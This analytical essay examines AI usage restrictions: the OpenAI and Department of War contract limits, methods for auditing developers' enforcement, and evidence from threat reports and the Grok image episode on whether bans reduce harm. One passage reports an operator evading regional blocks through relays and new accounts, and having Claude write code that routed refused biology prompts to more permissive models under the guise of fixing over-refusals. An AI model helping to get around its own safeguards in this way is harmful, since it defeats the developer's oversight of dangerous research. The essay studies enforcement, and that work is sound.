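OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) argues that its limits are "more enforceable" than those in earlier agreements, including Anthropic's. OpenAI's three red lines prohibit using its models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a social credit system. OpenAI relies on three arrangements to protect these red lines. The models run only in the cloud, not on drones or other equipment in the field. OpenAI runs its own safety systems, including classifiers that it can update. Some of its engineers and safety researchers have security clearances and work with the government on the deployment.

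These arrangements would give OpenAI much more evidence than Anthropic had. OpenAI criticises other labs for reducing their technical safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies, and Lin's findings show that this fairly describes Claude Gov. If an analyst asked an OpenAI model to sort a million Americans' messages, a classifier might flag the request and an employee with security clearance might hear of it. OpenAI would then have a lawful inside source, whereas Microsoft had to rely on a newspaper for inside information. The employee could raise the matter with colleagues who hold the right clearance, but could face prosecution for telling the public.

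In its published account, OpenAI expects its classifiers to let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines, but doesn't explain whether its staff can read a flagged prompt on a classified network, how many of them will be there, or whether the safety systems may block a request during an operation. A classifier can't detect whether an officer approved a strike before it happened.

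A bigger problem is that much of the contract forbids only what other rules already forbid. The Department may use the system for "all lawful purposes", but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The main policy, Directive 3000.09, which the Department itself wrote, calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force but doesn't ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes can't loosen the limits. That is clearest for the directive, because the contract's testing requirement cites the version dated January 2023. But the clause on human control mentions "Department policy" without a date, so if the Department later required human control in fewer cases, it could argue that the contractual limit had narrowed too. An unpublished part of the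 contract might settle the question.

OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only deployment rules out. This is a real obstacle for a drone that loses its connection over a battlefield, but less of an obstacle for a system that chooses targets in a data centre and sends a list to weapons that need no further instructions. The model would then be choosing targets, the task that worries people most, while still running in the cloud.

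OpenAI announced stronger limits on surveillance after the first announcement. The original text banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing legal authorities. On 2 March OpenAI announced an added ban on intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. Including bought data matters because government agencies can often buy information, such as the movements of people's phones, that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

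The addition depends heavily on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Suppose an analyst buys the location records of 200,000 phones in a port city and has the model look for a foreign agent. Nearly all the phones belong to Americans, and the model has to track every one to find the suspicious pattern. The Department could say it was deliberately tracking only the foreigner. OpenAI might see the whole request and still be unable to show a breach.

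Amodei was harsher in an internal memo that leaked to the press and later became part of the court record. He called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the Department had said about it as lies. He was writing about a competitor that had just taken on work his own company had lost, and the passages the court quotes don't explain what he thought was wrong with the technology. The contract's wording is better evidence than his opinion, and it suggests that OpenAI can probably detect more than Anthropic could, but its terms forbid less.

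If OpenAI found a breach, its stated remedy would be to end the contract. The customer would then have the same power to exclude OpenAI that it had over Anthropic. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation of Anthropic and asked for its own terms to be open to every lab. Shared terms would have helped, because a customer can't easily replace a supplier if all the others insist on the same limits. The appeals ruling has made it riskier for each lab to insist on them.

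OpenAI also kept "full discretion" over its safety systems and may update them while the military is using the model. Anthropic had no such control over Claude Gov. If the Department mainly feared that a vendor might interfere with an operation, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more than Anthropic's. The Department accepted OpenAI's arrangement, which suggests that it cared more about who decides which uses are allowed, or about Anthropic's public opposition, than about technical control.

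### Whether a vendor should limit lawful operations

The government's case rests on democratic accountability and doesn't depend on the insults that went with it. Congress, the president and the courts decide what the American military may do, and voters can replace the politicians among them. Voters did not elect Amodei, and if his company can forbid a lawful operation because it finds the operation wrong, it has a say in military policy without answering to the public for the results. A future supplier might have much worse values than Anthropic's, and might forbid the defence of an ally in which it has no commercial interest.

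There is also a practical argument against these restrictions. Michael says that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies, but even an offer to grant exceptions is impractical when missiles are already in flight. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that reserving control over lawful uses creates uncertainty the military shouldn't have to accept. The problem grows with the number of suppliers, because a commander whose software contains models from five companies can't be expected to remember five lists of forbidden operations.

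Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It defended the one on autonomous weapons mainly by arguing that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough and that a mistake could kill the wrong people. The developer knows a good deal about how its model fails, and Amodei presented the limits as based on that knowledge, not on second-guessing the military's expertise. The Department can reply that it has its own expertise in testing weapons. Since both have relevant knowledge, a limit that ends when the model passes agreed tests would serve them better than a permanent ban or no limit. It would also answer much of the objection that such limits are undemocratic, because the company would be certifying its product instead of deciding military policy.

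Anthropic argued that surveillance law has fallen behind. Existing rules are based on the assumption that watching millions of people takes an enormous staff. An agency that has bought a country's location data, browsing records and social media posts may lawfully own far more than its analysts could read, but a model can process all of it. "All lawful uses" would then permit surveillance that legislators never considered. The government also makes the first interpretation of the law, often in secret, so outsiders may have no chance to challenge it.

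This is a good reason for a limit but a weaker reason for a company to set it. A statute would bind the Department whichever model it bought. Until Congress passes one, a contractual ban at least forces the customer to ask for the power openly, as happened here. The ban offers little protection once the customer finds a vendor that doesn't object.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into all of the Department's contracts for AI services. In March the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for civilian agencies, proposed a similar clause for their contracts. Such a clause would affect much more than weapons and spying. For example, Anthropic's public policy requires a qualified person to review recommendations on asylum claims and bans the use of Claude to suggest whom the police should arrest. Under an "any lawful use"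 clause, a federal agency could skip that review and use Claude to suggest arrests, as long as no law prohibited it. Most of OpenAI's published limits would still apply because they repeat existing law, but its ban on tracking Americans through purchased data might not.

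## Whether outsiders can audit enforcement

OpenAI expects its classifiers to show whether the Department of War respects OpenAI's red lines, but nobody outside the two organisations can check the results. Outsiders can also check little of what developers claim about their ordinary customers. They could check more through an audit, in which someone independent of the developer examines its evidence to see whether it enforces its restrictions as it claims.

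Developers already publish transparency reports, but they choose and count the figures themselves. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) proposed such reports for AI, modelled on social media companies' regular reports on takedown requests and policy enforcement. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), for example, banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. Nearly 11% succeeded, up from about 3% in the previous six months, but Anthropic doesn't explain the rise. The page also gives a total of 15,079 child safety reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but the three categories under it add up to 14,825. A fourth category might explain the difference, but confirming that would take an auditor with access to the files.

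Testing a model isn't an audit of enforcement. Someone who asks Claude for ransomware learns whether the model and its filters allow it, but not what Anthropic does about customers who keep asking. Developers may also question their customers about how they use a model. Some people call this an audit too, but it examines the customers' conduct, not the developer's.

### What an auditor would need

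Each claim about enforcement needs its own evidence:

| The developer's claim | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| It applies the rules it publishes | The instructions its reviewers and classifiers work from, with dates |
| The accounts it acts against broke a rule | A random sample of flagged cases, with the conversations |
| It misses few violations | A random sample of unflagged accounts, or planted violations |
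| It treats customers alike | All its decisions, including decisions to do nothing |
| It corrects its mistakes | Appeals, the evidence users sent, and the time each answer took |
| Customers meet the conditions on high-risk uses | The developer's questions to customers, and their replies |

The auditor has to draw the samples, because a developer that selects them can leave out its mistakes. The internal instructions matter because the public rules are often vague. Anthropic's policy doesn't define "meaningfully review", for example, but an employee deciding whether a county broke that rule needs a working definition. Decisions to do nothing matter too, because a developer that bans small customers and ignores the same conduct by large ones would look strict to an auditor who saw only the bans.

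Some of the evidence an auditor needs doesn't exist. Under zero data retention, the developer keeps few conversations that its systems didn't flag, so the auditor has almost nothing to sample. By the time an auditor arrives in June, the developer will also have deleted most of April's API traffic. It could save a random sample each week, but only if its contracts allowed that. Where the terms require a customer's staff to review the AI's recommendations, logs don't show whether they did. The auditor can check only whether the developer asked for proof and what it did with the answers.

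### Reading accounts at random

Flagged cases are easy to check. If an auditor reads a random sample of 400 and finds that 200 were real violations, the precision is about 50%, give or take five percentage points.

Missed violations take far more work. Suppose the auditor reads *n* random unflagged accounts and finds no violation. If a share *q* of all unflagged accounts contained one, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *q* gives:

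*q* ≈ 3/*n*

An auditor who reads a random sample of *n* accounts and finds no missed violators can say with 95% confidence that the share of missed violators is below 3/*n*. If the share were higher, the auditor would have had less than a 5% chance of finding none. The table assumes that each account takes ten minutes to read.

| Share of missed violators to rule out | Accounts to read | Working time |
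|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 50,000 hours, or about 25 people for a year |

Even the largest of these samples gives only a rough estimate of recall when violations are rare. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts and its system has caught 90 violators. If an auditor reads 300,000 of the other accounts and finds no violators, the system probably missed fewer than 100. Its recall could then be anywhere from 47% (90 out of 190) to 100%. To confirm a recall of at least 90%, the auditor would have to show that the system missed no more than ten violators, which would mean reading nearly 3 million accounts.

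The auditor can save time by oversampling accounts that scored just below the threshold for a flag, then correcting for the oversampling. This works if the system gives most missed violators fairly high scores. It doesn't find kinds of violation that the classifier wasn't trained to recognise, so part of the sample should still come from low-scoring accounts.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every violation. A reviewer who recognises only half of them can claim only that the missed share is below 6/*n*. If a rule requires human review, and the account looks the same whether or not that review happened, the reviewer can't recognise any violations, so a clean sample of any size gives no evidence about the missed share.

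### Planting violations

An auditor can also measure recall by breaking the rules on purpose. The developer's management agrees to the test but doesn't tell the staff who run enforcement. The auditor then opens ordinary-looking accounts and commits, say, 100 violations. If the developer catches 80, the best estimate of its recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71–87%. With 800 caught out of 1,000, the interval narrows to 77–82%.

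Auditing with test accounts takes far less work than reading 300,000 accounts, and it also shows what happens after detection. The auditor can see how long each account stays open, whether a banned tester can return with a new email address, and whether an appeal with an invented excuse succeeds.

The interval accounts for chance but not for planted violations that differ from real ones. Alfano and colleagues' probe, for instance, did much better on generated attacks than on sessions recorded in deployment. Some planted violations should therefore imitate real ones that the developer learned about from outside tips, since its own systems may have missed those.

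Other violations are hard to plant. Making child abuse images is a crime, so a test of image matching needs harmless pictures that the developer adds to its database for the test. Fully imitating a distillation campaign with 25,000 fraudulent accounts would be very expensive. Planted tests are best for rare violations that a tester can commit cheaply and legally, while random sampling is better for common ones that a reviewer can recognise.

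### Tests without the developer's help

Some products built on commercial models are public, so researchers can look for violations without asking anyone. In OpenAI's GPT Store, people publish customised versions of ChatGPT, each with a name, a description and suggested opening questions. *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) examined the medical ones.

In January 2026 the researchers searched the store for 171 medical terms and removed irrelevant results by hand, which left 6,233 chatbots. They studied 1,500 of these: the 1,000 with the most conversations, 250 from the middle of the ranking and 250 from the bottom. A Gemini model read each chatbot's name, description and opening questions, then scored the risk that the chatbot broke OpenAI's rules on health consultations, scams, privacy or illegal activity. A clustering program divided the scores into two groups at 0.45, and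 the researchers counted every chatbot above that score as a violator.

By this measure, 49.8% of the chatbots broke the rules. The rate was 54.3% among the most used, 48.0% in the middle group and 33.6% among the least used. Human reviewers checked a random fifth and agreed with Gemini in about 90% of cases.

That figure is based on Gemini's assessment of the chatbots' listings, not their conversations. OpenAI's policy at the time forbade tailored medical advice without a professional's involvement, and a listing may not mention a doctor who is involved. Ogundoyin and colleagues also found the policy vague, for instance on whether a disclaimer makes a difference, so they had to write their own criteria. The human reviewers judged the same listings by the same criteria, so their agreement with Gemini shows that it applied the criteria consistently, but not that OpenAI would have reached the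 same verdicts. In a separate test of accuracy, the researchers sent the chatbots a diagnostic question from a medical exam, and five refused on the grounds that they could not give medical advice. This suggests that most of the chatbots will discuss a diagnosis, although an exam question about an imaginary patient is not clearly a request for tailored advice.

OpenAI may have failed to enforce its rule, or it may have read the rule more loosely than the researchers did. An auditor with OpenAI's internal instructions could tell which. The study's finding on privacy policies needs less interpretation. Of 170 chatbots that could exchange data with outside services, 97 had no privacy policy that the researchers could open.

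Earlier studies found violations outside medicine. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) describes chatbots that openly offered services OpenAI had banned, including romantic companions with opening lines such as "Share your darkest secrets with me". It also warns that people can evade keyword bans by using synonyms. Ogundoyin and colleagues report that a later project, GPTracker, flagged more than 2,000 violations in the GPT Store.

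None of these studies can measure recall, the share of violations that OpenAI catches, because outsiders see only the chatbots it hasn't removed. The 747 apparent violators in the sample would look like a small remainder if OpenAI had already taken down 20,000 medical chatbots, but like neglect if it had taken down ten. Researchers could learn more by reporting 100 clear violations through the ordinary complaint form and counting how many were still in the store a month later. That would test how OpenAI responds to complaints, though not how well it finds violations by itself.

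Products that aren't public are even harder for outsiders to audit. For example, no store lists the tools that employers use to rank job applicants through an API, so outsiders can't search for them.

### Rules against testing

To test whether a developer detects requests for ransomware, a researcher has to make such requests, which may itself break the usage policy. OpenAI's October 2025 policy explicitly prohibited "unsolicited safety testing", and its current policy still forbids customers to circumvent its safeguards. A researcher who finds a gap in enforcement may therefore have to admit a violation to publish the finding, and may lose the account needed to repeat the test.

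*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) reports that developers often claimed to support independent research without saying when it would comply with their policies. Enforcement against researchers was often lax, but they couldn't rely on that. Some companies had begun to use their terms to deter some kinds of research, especially into copyright. Existing protections covered research into security flaws but not other good-faith research, such as a study of whether chatbots give medical advice. Klyman reports that none of seven major developers had a comprehensive exemption for researchers. He also reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour.

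A safe harbour is a promise not to punish research done in good faith and under agreed rules. It has to protect researchers from losing their accounts as well as from lawsuits, because developers rarely sue users and usually close their accounts instead. Five of the 13 companies in the latest Transparency Index disclose that they give outside researchers API credits, but credits only pay for requests and don't stop a developer from closing the account.

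Developers can object that criminals would claim to be researchers. Requiring researchers to register their plans with a university or another independent body before they start would make that much harder. Developers could also refuse protection to anyone who published working malware or harmed a real person.

If a developer exempts a researcher's account from bans in advance, the researcher can't test whether the developer would have banned an ordinary user. An independent body could instead register the test and keep the registration sealed until the test is over. The developer would treat the account like any other and, if it banned the account, restore it once the researcher proved that the test had been registered.

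### What developers disclose

The most systematic record of disclosure is *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual index led by researchers at Stanford. The 2023 edition scored ten developers of general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no questions, including whether they disclosed how they enforced their usage policies, gave users a reason when they acted against them, and had a procedure for appeals. Klyman reports that all ten disclosed which uses they allowed and prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced the policy, and only two gave users any justification for acting against them.

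In the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, several companies explained their enforcement for the first time, and the average score rose from 37 to 58 out of 100. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average then fell to about 41. Part of the fall may come from stricter questions and a different set of companies, but seven of the nine companies that appeared in both editions scored lower. Companies also became less willing to take part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies contacted prepared a report for the index, compared with 7 of 23 in 2025.

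Developers averaged 69% on usage policies, higher than on most other subjects, but mainly because two of the five questions were easy. All 13 companies disclosed who may use their models and for what. The other three questions covered how the developer enforces the policy, whether it publishes enforcement statistics, and whether the rules vary by region. Only Anthropic got all three points, while OpenAI got one and Meta none.

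Wan and colleagues cite OpenAI as an example of decline. In 2024 the company described a system of classifiers and human reviewers that led to warnings, suspensions and bans. In 2025 its document about the o3 model contained little more on enforcement than a statement that the model can refuse to generate an image if a prompt may break the rules. The 2025 edition dropped the questions about reasons and appeals, so it no longer tracks whether a banned user can challenge the decision.

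A high score is evidence that a developer is open about its enforcement, not that it enforces well. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which contains the index's scoring of Anthropic, shows that Anthropic earned the point for enforcement statistics by publishing its own totals of bans, appeals and overturned bans. The scoring rules also give that point to a developer that reports not enforcing its policy at all.

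Few companies publish the figures needed to interpret their ban totals. Wan and colleagues found that none of the companies they studied gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a rise in bans reflects stricter enforcement or more customers.

### Whether any law requires an audit

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, comes closest to letting outsiders audit enforcement. It requires companies to apply their own terms diligently and proportionately, and requires services that host users' content to give reasons when they remove something or suspend an account. Once the European Commission has designated them, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also pay for a yearly independent audit, which covers how they apply their terms, and give approved researchers access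 to some of their data.

Legislators designed these rules for services that store or spread what people post, but much AI use doesn't fit that description. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only certain features of the Claude.ai app, because Anthropic considers the rest outside the law's scope. Anthropic also notes that the official reporting templates don't always suit a service like Claude.ai. Even a full audit of the app wouldn't show how Anthropic deals with an employer that ranks applicants through the API.

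The EU AI Act doesn't require developers to enforce their usage policies, but it can cover some enforcement indirectly. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons. A developer that relies on classifiers and bans to reduce these risks may have to show the Commission that they work. The Commission has been able to penalize violations since August 2026. This duty is unlikely to cover enforcement against a landlord who uses a model to reject tenants without human review.

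Audits under American rules will probably have a similar focus. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes an Illinois law signed in July as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. The law resembles those in California and New York that require developers to publish safety frameworks. If a framework relies on bans to stop cyberattacks, an auditor might examine those bans, but would have little reason to look at the rules on licensed advice or hiring.

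The White House accord is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until those standards exist, it is unclear whether the auditors will see any decisions about customers. An auditor could confirm that a company has a safety team and a written procedure without reviewing any banned accounts.

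### Privacy and trade secrets

The main objection to outside audits is that they expose private conversations to another set of readers. Almost everyone in a random sample of unflagged accounts is innocent, and many people tell a chatbot about their illnesses, marriages or legal troubles. Klyman warns that close monitoring of users can lead to privacy violations where data protection is weak.

Several measures would reduce the harm. The auditor can work on the developer's systems, where software removes names and records every file the auditor opens. Planted tests don't require real users' conversations, so it makes sense to start with them and keep random samples small. A model can also do most of the reading, as Claude did in Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers. But if Claude and the classifier miss the same violations, the sample will wrongly appear free of violations. People would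 still have to read some conversations to measure Claude's errors, which the pilot didn't allow.

Asking users to volunteer their conversations would solve the privacy problem but ruin the sample, since a fraudster is unlikely to volunteer.

Developers can also argue that disclosing how enforcement works would reveal trade secrets or help people evade it. The risk of evasion is a good reason not to publish a classifier's threshold, because a spammer could adjust messages until they scored just below it. But it doesn't justify withholding the threshold from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement and publishes only the results.

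The reasons companies give for withholding information, such as trade secrecy, have little to do with enforcement. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic described information as proprietary for 27 of the index's 100 questions, but it got full marks on usage policies in the same edition. Google said that exact figures on computing power could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed how they protect their models from theft, which is at least as sensitive as the number of appeals they receive.

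If an audit is confidential, the public has to trust the auditor. A firm that hopes the developer will hire it again has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce that incentive by choosing the auditor and charging the developer for the work. The auditor could also publish the sample sizes, the error rates and a list of any evidence the developer refused to provide, without revealing users' conversations or classifier thresholds.

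## Whether use restrictions reduce harm

A use restriction reduces harm if people suffer less with it than they would have without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the restriction, so any estimate has to use a stand-in, such as the months before the restriction, a similar group it didn't cover, or what banned users did next.

Restrictions can reduce harm through deterrence, when people who would have broken the rule don't try, and through incapacitation, when a violator loses access to a tool they need. Displacement offsets some of this reduction, because a barred user may do the same thing through another account, product or model.

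Suppose 100 fraudsters each plan to cheat ten people with a model's help, which would make 1,000 victims. The risk of losing their accounts leads 20 of them to give up, which spares 200 people. The developer bans another 40 halfway through, when each has cheated five people. The bans would spare another 200 people if all 40 stopped, but 30 switch to another model and carry on, so the bans spare only 50. In total, the restriction prevents 250 of the 1,000 frauds.

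The developer would report 40 bans even if all 40 fraudsters had switched models and the restriction had prevented nothing. If each fraudster had held 25 accounts, it would report 1,000 bans without having prevented any more harm. Deterrence lowers the count, because people who never try are not banned. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 therefore do not show how much harm the company prevented.

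The argument that restrictions reduce harm has five premises:

1. Some people follow the rule, or fear losing access if they break it.
2. Developers remove others before they have done most of their harm.
3. The model's help makes a real difference to how much harm they do.
4. People who lose access can't easily get equally good help elsewhere.
5. The restriction doesn't cost honest users more than it saves potential victims.

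### What banned operations had already done

Developers' threat reports are the best evidence on whether developers act in time. They describe what violators had achieved and sometimes what the violators did afterwards. The table draws on Anthropic's September 2026 report and OpenAI's February 2026 report.

| Operation | What it had achieved | What happened after the developer acted |
|---|---|---|
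| Surveillance platform in Mali | Coverage of about 25 million SIM cards | It kept running |
| Weapons cell in Yemen | A test flight of a guided rocket, apparently a failure | The cell still had its own simulation software |
| Platform for life scientists | Covert access to Claude for dozens of researchers | It regained access within days |
| Alibaba's distillation campaign | Nearly 5,000 accounts in its first pool | It quickly switched to a second pool |
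| Chinese campaign against a Japanese politician | A draft plan, which ChatGPT refused to improve | It went ahead without ChatGPT |

In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a system that lets the state intelligence service compile a dossier on any phone number without showing a court order. Anthropic banned him, but the ban left the surveillance in place because the finished system ran on the customer's own machines with local models. The ban may slow later improvements if he can't find another programming assistant.

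The ban on the Yemeni cell probably achieved more. The cell was using Claude to write guidance software, and when the rocket test failed, its members came back to Claude within hours to find out why. They evidently still needed help, and Anthropic has no evidence that they ever fielded a working weapon. But Anthropic can't see what they did after the ban, and their simulation software didn't depend on Claude.

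A ban reduces harm most when the harm depends on continuous access to a model. The dating apps on which Claude posed as human users needed about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Without a model, three quarters of the profiles would have stopped replying until the studio connected a replacement. The Malian consultant needed Claude only until his program worked, so a ban could have prevented the harm only if it came before then.

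Anthropic banned the account of a company building a tool to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf while the tool was still at the pilot stage. It found no evidence that the later stages, such as infiltrating private chat groups, had reached real targets. A ban this early could prevent nearly all the harm, provided the company didn't finish the tool with another model.

Other claims of early disruption are weaker. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, and Anthropic says it intervened before the network could build a genuine audience. However, the network was already publishing coordinated articles in September 2025, and the report covers only operations that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards, so the network ran for at least three months. Most of its content drew little response in that time. The network might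 never have found an audience, in which case the ban prevented very little.

### How much the model's help mattered

The reach of propaganda may depend more on the accounts that post it than on the model that writes it. OpenAI found that a Russian network had generated seven posts from a single prompt, and that six of them appeared on X under different accounts. One post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, got 57. Removing the large account would probably have reduced the network's reach far more than cutting off its access to ChatGPT.

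The campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister, supports the same conclusion. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign, but the model refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a report on the campaign, which had started anyway. It largely failed. The most popular image that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views, and the videos had fewer than ten each. The refusal may have made the campaign less effective, but the user reported that social media companies had also removed almost 200 of its accounts within days.

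A romance scam run from Cambodia depended more on AI. The scammers used an automated chatbot to greet Indonesian men who had clicked on their advertisements, and ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. From what the scammers typed, OpenAI estimated that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though it couldn't verify this. If they made $3,000 a day and needed a week to set up a replacement, the ban would have saved their victims about $21,000, which is worthwhile even though it only delays the scam. OpenAI doesn't report what the scammers did next.

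A model seems to make the largest difference in software. One consultant built a national interception system, which would normally take a team of engineers. A French-speaking hacker, working alone and entirely on stolen API keys, got into the internal systems of at least 14 organisations. So the model's help matters most when violators can finish something and keep it.

### Where violators go next

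Anthropic's account of the platform for life scientists describes displacement in unusual detail because the platform's operator kept returning. Anthropic banned the accounts linked to the chikungunya grant application, then worked with partners to take down the relay networks that the platform had used to get around Anthropic's regional blocks. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform again through consumer subscriptions under new identities.

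The operator also changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Before release, it tested the change with prompts that Claude normally refuses, and the test failed if any reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, since the operator had described the task as fixing excessive refusals. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit the results. Neither the ban nor the filter stopped the work, although they may have made it slower and more expensive.

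A second virologist, who worked on bird flu, got worse help because Anthropic's filters blocked this kind of research on its stronger models. The researcher instead sent thousands of messages over several weeks to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. Displacement to a weaker tool can therefore still reduce harm. The filters caused this displacement, though, and the written rule would have had little effect without them. Anthropic can't tell whether the researcher was using another company's stronger model at the same time.

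Some operations return in a different form. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that when the Russian operation returned to ChatGPT, it used the same fake news sites as in 2024 but far fewer AI-generated images. VIGINUM, a French agency, saw the same change after OpenAI and Meta had exposed the operation. Exposure may have pushed the operators away from images, but they also began making more short videos, apparently with other companies' tools.

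OpenAI now gives Stop News a lower impact score than in 2024 because the original score relied on partnerships with British websites, which investigators later found the operators had probably faked by exploiting flaws in those sites. The lower score is therefore not an effect of the ban. The operation's audience was still small in 2025, when its main X account had 172 followers, but it may have been nearly as small before the ban.

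Many violators go to great trouble to use American models, presumably because they expect the alternatives to be worse, so losing access is a setback for them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups that reached ChatGPT from China through VPNs, although they could have run Chinese open-weight models without risking a ban. OpenAI doesn't know why they chose ChatGPT. A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to get into an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed.

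How much a ban hinders misuse depends on the task. Someone who writes love letters for a scam doesn't need the most capable model, and the Chinese programme behind the Takaichi campaign already ran DeepSeek and Qwen on its own machines. Someone looking for unknown flaws in security software probably gains much more from the best model. Bans should therefore reduce harm more when the misuse is difficult, until open-weight models can do the difficult work too.

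Readers can't tell from threat reports what share of banned users move elsewhere. A developer notices the ones who come back and may hear about a few more from another company. OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on its platform in Kenya, and the tip led Anthropic to an operator who was using Claude to write fake grassroots posts. But when a fraudster disappears, developers can't see whether he has switched to a downloaded model or given up fraud. They could roughly estimate the share who move to each other's services, though not to downloaded models, by choosing 200 banned groups at random and checking how many appeared on those services within three months. They could do this through the channels they already use to share evidence.

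### Grok's sexualised images

The chatbot Grok is the best-measured case of a written ban that was not backed by technical limits. Anyone on X could ask Grok's public account to alter a photograph, and it would post the result publicly. As users began asking it to undress women and children, an X spokesperson said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as if they had uploaded it, according to TechSpot. Those consequences included permanent suspension.

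*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) used data on Grok's posts to measure what happened. The dates of the product changes also draw on Holyrood's reporting.

| Date | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 December 2025 | X launched the image feature, and Elon Musk posted examples | More than 4.4 million images in nine days, against 311,762 in the nine days before |
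| 8–9 January 2026 | X limited image generation to paying users | Significantly fewer images |
| 14 January 2026 | X barred edits that put real people in revealing clothing | Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits |

Conger and colleagues estimate that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated that there were about 3 million sexualised images over a slightly longer period, including images of men and children. It found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 images, and estimated from this that Grok had made more than 23,000. These totals depend on how "sexualised" is defined, and the Center included people in swimwear. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*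 (2026) reports a similar result from a separate collection, in which 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing.

The number of images rose fourteenfold when X made them easy to create and Musk drew attention to the feature, then fell when X limited who could create them. X's threat of suspension did not prevent the increase, and users don't seem to have been very afraid of it. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d* looked at the 20 most prolific Grok users and found that only six had joined in 2025. Several had older accounts, which they would presumably have protected if they had expected to lose them.

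The rule may still have had some effect, since nobody knows how many images people would have made without it. It also covered only part of the problem, because X threatened to punish illegal content, and whether it is illegal to edit a stranger into a bikini depends on the country. Sexualised images of children are much more clearly illegal, but 29 of the 101 in the Center's sample were still online on 15 January, a day after X announced its strictest limit.

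Regulators probably contributed to the fall. Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun investigations, and *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes governments threatening to suspend X and Grok altogether. X tightened its limits under this pressure, so the episode doesn't show that a developer would do the same voluntarily. It also doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the technical limits rather than to bad publicity, which may have led some users to stop on their own.

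Some of the activity probably moved to Grok's own app and website, where the limits on X didn't apply and people could still make sexual images in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the app continued to undress real people. No public count covers these images. Moving from public to private images would still reduce harm even if the number stayed the same, because a woman suffers less when an altered photograph of her stays on one man's phone than when her colleagues see it under her own post. The reduction would be smaller if people then shared the private images elsewhere.

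### AI-made advertising in the 2026 midterms

Election advertising seems to be another good test, because OpenAI bans political campaigning. Nieman Lab reported in November 2026 that campaigns had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the US midterms, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024. This increase does not necessarily mean that the ban failed.

The spending total doesn't support this conclusion without data on which tools the campaigns used. An ad made with an OpenAI model might well break OpenAI's rule, while the same ad made with Claude might be allowed because Anthropic no longer bans ordinary campaign content. A campaign that used a downloaded video model may have accepted no restriction on political content at all. Spending would look the same whether every campaign ignored OpenAI's rule or switched to another tool because of it.

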